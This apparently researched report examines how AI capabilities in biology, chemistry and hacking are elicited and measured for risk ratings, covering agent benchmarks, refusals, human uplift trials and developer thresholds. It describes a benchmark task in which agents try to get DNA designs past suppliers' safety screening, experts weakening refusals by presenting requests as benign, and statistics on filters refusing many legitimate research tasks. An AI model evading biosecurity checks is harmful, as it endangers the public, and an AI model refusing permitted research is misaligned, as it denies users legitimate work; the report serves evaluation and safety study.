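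GPT-5.2 Pro's interface did not accept the file types used in some sequence tasks, which artificially lowered its score on the versions that supplied sequences as files. A reader who saw only the score might have mistaken this for a weakness in biology.

Part of the gain from tools may be weak evidence of danger, though. If a model scores higher because it can look up a paper, a person with a search engine could often find the same paper. Uplift studies subtract what people can do with the internet alone, so a large benchmark gain from web search may be much smaller in such a study. Gains from writing and running code are less likely to shrink, since many people could not do that work themselves.

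### Agent tasks in ABC-Bench

Question sets cannot show whether a model can turn its knowledge into finished work. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe how their team at SecureBio spent 2025 moving from tests of what models know about biology to tests of whether they expand harmful capabilities. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, present one result of this work, a benchmark with three types of task:

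- Fragment Design: the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a longer piece.
- Screening Evasion: the agent tries to get a design past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.
- Liquid Handling Robot: the agent writes code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA.

Agents could run code, and for the last two tasks they could also search the web. A program marked each result and gave partial credit. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. They also paid biologists with a doctorate or similar experience to do the tasks by writing code without AI, with up to five hours each. These experts worked for 175 hours in total. The scores below leave out refused attempts, and an asterisk means the model refused at least half of its attempts.

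| Participant | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | Refused over 90% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | Refused all | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | Refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Refused all | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
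| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Experts (mean) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The best models scored at or near 1.00 on Fragment Design and on programming the robot, which both have published methods and documentation. Scores were lower on Screening Evasion, which has no published protocol, and Liu and colleagues conclude that models are weaker at applying their knowledge to new problems. Refusals could have distorted this comparison, since they left several of the strongest models without a usable score on Screening Evasion, but the four models that did not refuse show the same pattern, averaging 0.85 on Fragment Design, 0.70 on the robot and about 0.55 on Screening Evasion.

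The experts probably did worse than they could have. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* explains that models outpaced them most consistently at coding, but a biologist would normally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. Liu and colleagues also suspect that early feedback would have raised the experts' scores. People have elicitation headroom too, so the models' lead over them is larger on this test than it would be in ordinary work.

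The same emphasis on code limits what ABC-Bench can show about biology, and the benchmark does not test the physical parts of a biological project. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that once an agent has found the right information, it can do most of the work by writing programs. Any headroom in these tasks may resemble headroom in hacking because the tasks resemble software work.

### The robot experiment

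In June 2025, the same team checked whether success in simulation carried over to a laboratory. They used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model that had done well on the robot task. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, told it where the materials were and showed it webcam photographs of the robot. The model wrote a script, and the assistant tried to run it. If the script failed, the assistant passed the error message back and asked for a correction.

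The model consistently fixed these errors in one round. Most of them involved the exact names the robot's software uses for equipment. Once a script compiled, it ran without further changes, and all three experiments produced correctly assembled DNA.

The success rate was higher than in simulation, which is unusual because real laboratories normally add problems. Liu and colleagues think the difference came from how thoroughly the scripts were checked. In the simulated task, the model could use the robot's simulator but did not always do so thoroughly before submitting. In the laboratory, the human assistant kept returning errors to the model until none were left. A scaffold that required every script to pass through the simulator first might elicit the same ability without a person.

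This is good evidence of headroom in a biology task, but it does not measure how much. The laboratory version also included kit instructions and photographs, used a different robot model, and was run only three times. A controlled version would add only the forced check to the simulated task.

The spread of the benchmark scores also suggests that the robot task had room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.51 with a standard error of 0.14 over ten runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.44. This is close to the roughly 0.5 expected if every run scored either 0 or 1, so most runs probably scored near 0 or 1. If each run independently had about a 50% chance of success, five runs would include at least one success about 97% of the time, and the simulator could help identify it.

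On Screening Evasion, by contrast, the same model scored 0.39 with a standard error of 0.01. It apparently fell short in much the same way each time, so repeating the test would add little. Averaging over several versions of a task can also make runs look more alike than they are, but the difference between 0.14 and 0.01 is large. Better tools or further training might still help.

### Refusals as a separate cause of low scores

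A model that refuses a task may score zero, the same as a model that cannot do it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing in ABC-Bench, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, refused every attempt at Screening Evasion. If Liu and colleagues had counted refusals as failures, the newer model would have appeared to lose an ability that it may well have kept or improved. They worded the task to conceal its purpose, but the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models still detected that purpose.

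Many refusals come from filters that providers often put in front of a model, which can block a request before the model processes it. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports results on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that each conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and scaffold, between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks were refused, depending on the combination. For GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones, apparently because the filters react to words such as "pathogen". LatchBio, which designed the benchmark, is a biotechnology company with an interest in fewer refusals.

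Evaluators have several ways to correct for this. The simplest is to leave refused attempts out of the average, as Liu and colleagues did. That works well only if refusals are rare or the refused tasks are as difficult as the others. Suppose a model refuses a share r of the tasks and averages s on the rest. Its score without refusals would lie somewhere between

(1 − r)s and (1 − r)s + r.

If s is 0.7, the range runs from 0.63 to 0.73 when r is 0.1, and from 0.35 to 0.85 when r is 0.5. If the model refuses everything, the range runs from 0 to 1.

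SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge shows how correcting for refusals can affect a ranking. On the questions they answered, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. If every refusal counts as zero, the scores fall to about 53% and 51%, and GPT-5.2 Pro's ten-point lead nearly disappears. Without any refusals, GPT-5.2 Pro could have scored anywhere from 53% to 69%.

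Excluding refusals from a score can also discard evidence of ability. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of its Screening Evasion attempts but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. In ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which agents use biological design software, the model stated a refusal in every run of one task but still earned some credit. It declined, suggested a safer alternative, and then completed work that also met the original request. Excluding those runs leaves out work that a user would have received. SecureBio therefore reports ABC-Bench results both with refusals counted as zeros and with refused attempts excluded.

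Testers can remove some refusals with the developer's help. OpenAI turned off its biological content filter for SecureBio's tests, but GPT-5.5 itself still refused some requests, which left too few usable ABLE runs for firm conclusions. A developer can go further by testing a version trained to comply, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Whether refusals count as headroom depends on who might use the model. Someone with the weights can train the refusals away. Someone with an ordinary account has to find a wording that works. SecureBio's experts sometimes weakened GPT-5.5's refusals by presenting a request as benign, though they did not try systematically to break the safeguards. A low score caused by refusals is therefore evidence that the safeguards work to some degree, but not that the model lacks the ability.

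### How the design of a test changes its meaning

In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, a RAND paper based partly on the institute's own tests, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that agent evaluations in biology are useful but easy to misread. The implications of a result for risk depend on how evaluators define, design, run, score and document the test, and evaluators often leave these choices implicit.

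The scoring rule alone can reverse a test's conclusion. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight agents on designing DNA segments, working with a benchtop DNA synthesiser and writing laboratory protocols. All eight produced biologically coherent designs in some attempts. Counting any success as a pass would give eight passes, while requiring reliable performance might give several failures from the same runs. Occasional success is less useful to someone who must pay for laboratory work to find out whether a design functions.

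Results also depend on how the task is defined. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether seven agents could choose and operate specialised biological software. The agents managed the first interactions with the software, which could lower the expertise needed to use it, but the report recommends testing separately whether they can design anything with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects agents to increasingly coordinate several such programs across planning, laboratory automation and repeated improvement (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026). Tests of single steps would miss any headroom that comes from combining steps.

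Testers also need to document which version of a model they used. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026) reported that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic withholds this and other research biology functions from general users of its most capable model. An outside team with an ordinary account would therefore test a restricted product, and a negative finding would not apply to the model inside the company.

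### Chemistry

There is far less public evidence on chemical weapons assistance. *AI and biological risk* notes that the two companies it covers concentrate their tests on biological weapons, which they consider disproportionately dangerous. Where a developer's threshold covers both kinds of weapon, chemical risk can therefore receive the same rating as biological risk without comparable testing.

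Chemistry tests usually consist of written questions. If a model answers them from memory in a single attempt, its score doesn't measure how well it would do with search, calculation software and several attempts.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model helped non-experts write new plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and improve existing ones, compared with public tools alone. Specialists reviewed the plans. The instructions in plans written with the model's help sometimes received ratings equal to those of experts, but the study confirmed a material improvement only in the radiological domain.

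For chemistry, this is a negative finding about one model under one set of conditions. It is more informative than a quiz because people could work with the model on a longer task. But failing to confirm an improvement does not show that none exists, especially when public sources already help people a good deal. The comparison varied access to the model but not the quality of the elicitation, so it cannot show how much more the model might have contributed with better tools.

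General chemistry research does little to fill the gap. *ChemEval* (2024) tested 12 models, including some specialised in chemistry, under several prompt settings, but the models are now old and the benchmark does not measure weapons assistance. Chemists have also connected language models to tools that plan and carry out ordinary laboratory syntheses. Those demonstrations make it plausible that tools would raise scores on hazardous chemistry tasks, but do not show by how much.

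There seems to be no public re-run of a chemical weapons test comparable to Naptime's work on hacking or METR's on chip programs, though developers may have run such comparisons privately. The nearest substitute is the set of enzyme calculations in LABBench2, where code execution helped a lot. Tools would probably also help with chemistry questions that depend on calculation or on finding a particular paper, but would help less with judgements that people learn through practice.

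A first re-run would take little effort. A developer could reuse its existing chemistry questions, prevent refusals, and give the same model literature search and calculation software, with the original run as the baseline. It would have to keep hazardous details private, but it could safely publish both scores. Without both, a low score on a chemistry quiz shows mainly that the model could not answer from memory.

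## Trials with human novices in biology

A model can't handle laboratory equipment, so evaluators often measure biological risk through uplift studies, which compare novices who can use models with novices who have only the internet. Two such trials from February 2026 seem to conflict. Novices with models were far more accurate on computer tasks than novices without them, but in a laboratory, models made no clear difference to how many people finished the work. Both trials suggest that novices got less from the models than they could have, so part of the headroom in biology may come from how people use the models.

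### What a trial with people measures

Let s(M, e, u) be the success rate of users u who work with model M under test conditions e, and let s₀(u) be the success rate of similar users with only the internet. The uplift is

s(M, e, u) − s₀(u).

Evaluators can raise the score in a hacking test by changing e, and in a trial with people they can also change u, for example by teaching participants to write better prompts or to photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. In a post for METR (2026), a co-author of the laboratory trial warns that such trials measure the combination of a model's ability and people's ability to use it. They may therefore underestimate what the model could contribute once people have had months to practise or build tools around it.

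Low uplift may also just mean that the internet group did well without a model, for example because a video taught the technique.

### Novices on computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology tasks, including the virology test and ABC-Bench. Ten participants with mostly non-technical backgrounds, such as English or film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long coding task, with or without models. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

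Participants with models could consult several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues report that these participants were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio: the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), in the group with models divided by the odds in the control group. Accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with models, at just over 17% compared with about 5% for the controls.

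The gains were large on most tests. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the virology test and from 16.7% to 77.8% on designing DNA fragments. The exception was a long virology task, on which controls scored 58.2% and participants with models scored 53.4%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, so the models had less to add.

### Models that did better alone

Zhang and colleagues also gave the written questions directly to models, with a plain prompt and no human help. The models often scored higher than the novices who used them.

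| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% | 24 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 18 |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | −7 |

Novices with models would have got about twice as many answers right on the molecular biology test if they had pasted each question into a strong model and submitted the reply unchanged, which is direct evidence of headroom. They had up to 90 minutes for each question, so they did not lack time. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the output, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

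Only part of the gap comes from novices failing to use the models well. Some comparisons pick the best of several models after the scores are known, which a user could not do. The gap also looks larger when novices are compared with newer models than the ones they used. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares the novices' 28% on the virology test with 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone, but that difference reflects both headroom and progress between models.

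People seem to do better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam, but the evidence is weak. The trial used only 18 of the exam's questions, with one participant on each, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early because a few participants found questions from the exam posted online.

The rest of the trial has weaknesses too. Ten people are too few to represent novices in general, however many questions they answer, and only two people attempted each question on most of the written tests. Some participants had already worked on evaluating models or writing prompts, so ordinary novices might have done worse. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

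Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. The figure comes from participants' written comments, so it includes anyone who did not mention a problem.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial with hands-on work. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory from June to August 2025. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles formed the core sequence.

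Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All of them took a four-hour course on using language models and were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group, with 77 people, could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 people had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

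Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

### What nine completions can rule out

With so few completions, one or two lucky participants could swing the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges. Two more successes in the model group would have changed the ratio between the groups from 0.79 to 1.18, turning an apparent harm into an apparent benefit.

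The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models reducing completions by three quarters or more than doubling them. It is evidence against a fourfold increase, which would have produced about 20 completions in the model group. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had expected an effect nearly that large in absolute terms, predicting that 12% would finish with the internet and 27% with models.

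The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone thought before the trial that there was a 30% chance that models double the odds and a 70% chance that they make no difference. The trial's non-significant result should lower that 30% only to about 22%.

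The size of the effect matters for policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 result is good evidence against a fivefold uplift for the models and users in the trial.

Results on individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded. In the model group, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, although Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several outcomes. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, but the steps are not independent, because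 an early lead carries over to later steps of the same task.

Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis that they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. If AI models had multiplied success by 1.42 on each of the three core tasks, completions of the core sequence would have risen 2.9-fold. The estimated multiplier for that sequence was only 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), so there is little sign that small gains compounded.

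### Why the two trials differ

The age of the models explains little of the difference between the two trials, because both used models from mid-2025. Participants in the laboratory trial even had GPT-5 for the last two weeks.

The choice of endpoint explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues scored each task separately, while the main result in the laboratory required success at three tasks. Growing cells is a fairer comparison because it is a single task. The odds of success at it were about 1.8 times as high with models, still well below 4.16.

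Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the nature of laboratory work. A benchmark question states the problem precisely, often in an expert's vocabulary, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. The models may also have been a poor way to learn movements and visual judgements. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

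Laboratory participants also had less practice with models than some of Zhang's did, and many used them lightly. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. The heaviest user consumed about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, whereas AISI allowed its hacking agents up to 50 million in a single attempt. The two figures are not equivalent, since an agent rereads its own history many times, but they show that the novices used little of the models' capacity.

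However, people who used more tokens per session or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This doesn't settle whether heavier use helps, because people who are struggling may ask for more help. Randomly assigning people to different amounts of training would settle it.

### Errors made before anyone picked up a pipette

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenge many people's view that the laboratory result showed hands-on skill was the main barrier. Their team from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to examine one part of the DNA assembly task that needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a method for joining them.

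The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people used in their last attempt and found that 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% from the original count. If everyone who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. But it suggests that the model group lost up to half its potential successes on this task because of bad advice or a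 failure to get good advice.

It is harder to determine how much of this was headroom in the 2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues expected the models to answer correctly if participants gave them enough context, and found that they performed poorly on badly written prompts. If a well-written prompt would have produced the right plan, the novices failed to elicit an ability the models had; otherwise, even better users would have needed extra tools. Testers could check by giving the same models a complete description of the participants' problem, first without tools and then with code execution. The gains on similar planning tasks in LABBench2 suggest that code would help.

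### Trials by AI developers

Developers have also run their own uplift trials, often with few participants. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier trials with only 8 to 10. Anthropic tested whether novices could plan how to acquire a biological weapon with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later from the Claude 4 models. It found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

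Small trials like these can detect only very large effects. With two groups of five people whose scores typically vary by 20 percentage points from person to person, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is nearly 30 points. So a small trial that finds no significant uplift is much weaker evidence than one that finds a large uplift.

OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 was larger, with 50 biologists and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the user's knowledge limits what a model can contribute, biologists should gain more than students, but chance could also explain the difference.

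More recently, Anthropic's trial for Claude Mythos Preview with doctoral-level biologists had 33 participants. Those with models averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although no plan was judged fully workable. Meta mentioned a novice trial for Llama 4 but published no numbers. All of these trials were planning exercises on a computer, so they cannot replace a laboratory trial.

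### Newer models, trained users and better interfaces

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the 2025 transcripts and handle poor prompts better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Any such increase would reflect progress between models rather than headroom in the old ones. That progress could reduce the headroom that comes from the user's skill, because a model that answers vague questions well depends less on the person asking.

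No one has directly tested the effect of better training for users. The training course in this trial lasted only four hours, and participants could not study the tasks or use the models outside their sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practise for months. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. But other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt, since participants had a stocked laboratory and models without safety classifiers, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

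Researchers disagree about how long hands-on skill will remain a barrier. Drawing on their SecureBio team's laboratory experience, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people often confuse basic technique with expert judgement. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult, but hardly anyone in either group finished the whole core sequence in eight weeks.

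Better interfaces might help with both kinds of skill, for example by using a camera to detect mistakes and point them out. Automation could remove some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn written requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells, and did not measure how much a novice would gain.

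### Comparison with a negative finding in hacking

Early hacking tests underestimated models mainly because testers withheld tools, feedback and repeated attempts. The laboratory trial avoided this flaw by giving participants several leading models, up to 156 hours and unlimited attempts, and by letting them measure their own results. Its negative finding is still fragile because few people finished, the users were inexperienced, and the models are now old.

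The choice of DNA pieces is an exception. Software can check whether a set of pieces would fit together before anyone enters the laboratory, so an agent that ran this check could catch a bad plan, much as Naptime's debugger caught a bad input. Better elicitation might fix this kind of error quickly, but it would help less directly with the 17 people who had a workable plan and still failed.

A faulty negative finding is also harder to correct in biology. Two Google researchers could re-run Meta's hacking tests on the same models, but a laboratory trial needs new novices each time, and this one cost $1.9 million. Most of that cost is fixed, but METR notes that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited, so a future trial could include both a 2025 and a 2026 model. Giving half of each group several weeks of training would then separate progress in the models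 from the headroom left by untrained users.

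## How developers' risk ratings changed from release to release

Test results affect safeguards only when a developer turns them into a rating, such as "below High" or "High". Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic between them raised ratings in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI research. None of the main increases came from retesting a released model with better elicitation and finding its old rating too low. Most came with a stronger model, and several were precautions because the developer could not rule out a hazardous ability. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of headroom, but the reports behind them show how differently developers elicit abilities in each field.

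### The main decisions

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices. In hacking, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

Anthropic's policy originally used AI Safety Levels, and ASL-3 was the first level to require much stricter safeguards. The policy now rates chemical and biological risk by two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

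Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 models had reached the alert thresholds for hacking and weapons of mass destruction, but not the critical levels. An alert threshold allows for some headroom because it prompts action while the measured score is still below the critical level.

| Date | System | Field | Decision |
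|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Biology and chemistry | Below High |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Biological, chemical and similar weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | High, as a precaution |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Hacking | Below High |
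| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Hacking | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Hacking | High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | AI research | Below High |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Biology and chemistry | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology and chemistry | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not |
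| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | AI research | Threshold not reached |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Biology and chemistry | CB-2 not reached |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's research as a whole | AI research | Threshold met, based on expected models |

The table has no hacking decisions from Anthropic. In its September system cards, Anthropic summarised hacking tests separately from the evaluations under its scaling policy and announced no threshold decision for them, although it restricts access to its models' hacking abilities.

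### Biology and chemistry: from o3 to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and judged it to be below High in biology. OpenAI (2025) describes the release as the first launch under the second version of its framework. Three months later, the company treated ChatGPT agent as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the new system could give a novice enough help to meet that threshold. But its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold.

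ChatGPT agent belonged to the same family as o3. It combined two existing products, one for researching a question across many sources and one for operating a web browser, and could also run code. Much of the change was therefore in the tools. The test results were mixed.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result |
|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | Above 20% at every stage of the process, as was o3 with browsing |
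| Virology troubleshooting | No higher than earlier models |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Highest of the models, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | Above 63%, the score of a strong expert, as were all models; below the 80% expert consensus |
| Literature questions that o3 usually got wrong | 4 of 10 right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |

SecureBio, which ran the literature test, found that the agent was roughly level with o3 except on tasks that benefited from retrieving and comparing many sources. The difference was probably real, because a model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right only about 5% of the time. Better tools would give the agent an advantage on those tasks, so part of the rise from o3 to ChatGPT agent may have been headroom in o3. However, nobody reported testing o3 with the agent's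 full set of tools.

Better testing also lowered one of o3's scores. OpenAI first reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol test, just above the median expert. It later removed more cases where the model could have found the answers online and reported a lower score, so the first one had overstated o3's capability.

ChatGPT agent's scores were probably too low on some tests. During SecureBio's testing, the product apparently changed and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, which lowered its scores on two question sets to below o3's. Seven outside experts also found it weaker on tasks that needed tools, possibly because of technical faults. The precaution was reasonable because some of the negative results came from a malfunctioning product.

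OpenAI used its biology tests as indicators for both biology and chemistry, so the High rating of July 2025 was not a separate finding about chemical weapons.

### Hacking: from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex

In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in hacking but expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI described the next release, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable but also below High. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced the first High rating in hacking in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

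A model had to pass all three of OpenAI's tests before the company would consider that it might be High. On two of them, GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models matched on professional capture-the-flag tasks. On CVE-Bench, where a model must exploit known flaws in real web applications, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 tasks three times, so the gap is about three runs.

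That small gap may have affected the rating. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model's operations were not consistent enough, and it associates CVE-Bench with consistency. If the pass mark was between 87% and 90%, the result could have depended on chance in a few runs.

The difference was clearer on the third test, a set of simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. OpenAI had added four scenarios for this release, so the table lists them separately.

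| Model | 11 older scenarios | 4 new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | Not run |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 |

OpenAI also ran both earlier Codex models on the new scenarios, so a change in the tests can't explain the improvement. But on the older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 5% chance of success on each trial would pass 56% of the time, so some of these differences are probably luck. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed.

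The earlier models may have had some headroom. On one of the new scenarios, they succeeded only when OpenAI supplied technical details that GPT-5.3-Codex worked out for itself. The earlier models evidently had some of the necessary skills, and a better scaffold might have helped them find the missing details.

Irregular ran its own tests with up to 1,000 turns per challenge. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had rated below High, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. It scored 100% to the newer model's 86% on simulated network attacks and 80% to 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and both models scored 53% on evading detection. But GPT-5.2 Thinking ran in Irregular's scaffold and GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's. Either Irregular's scaffold elicited more of the older model's ability, or these challenges did not measure the abilities that had improved. Testing both models in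 both scaffolds would show which.

OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating as a precaution. The company's simulated networks had no active defenders and fewer distractions than real ones, and the model solved none of the challenges in another of Irregular's tests, which required planning across several stages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in public, calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

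### Hacking: Astra's Critical rating

The step to Critical took another seven months. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model might reach Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did, after the company gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations. OpenAI says the rating means that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

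Of these revisions, this one comes closest to showing the same model doing better under better tests, but it is not a clear case of headroom. OpenAI's August assessment was a warning rather than a negative finding, and extra evaluations can resolve uncertainty without eliciting more ability. To show headroom, OpenAI would have to publish Astra's scores on the same tasks before and after improving the elicitation.

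If a risk threshold is defined by what a model can do with the right tools, testers have to look for those tools, and a poor score with a plain scaffold cannot justify a lower rating. Later ratings may rest on different definitions. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

### AI research: a threshold met by forecast

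As of October 2026, no developer was known to have declared that it had reached an AI research threshold. Anthropic did so on 10 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the preceding two weeks. The 26 October version included a warning that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, the company added that this had occurred in the past and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

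The threshold in Anthropic's policy can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress. The doubling can be one that Anthropic expects or one it has observed, and Zinner reports that the November decision relied on expectations about future models.

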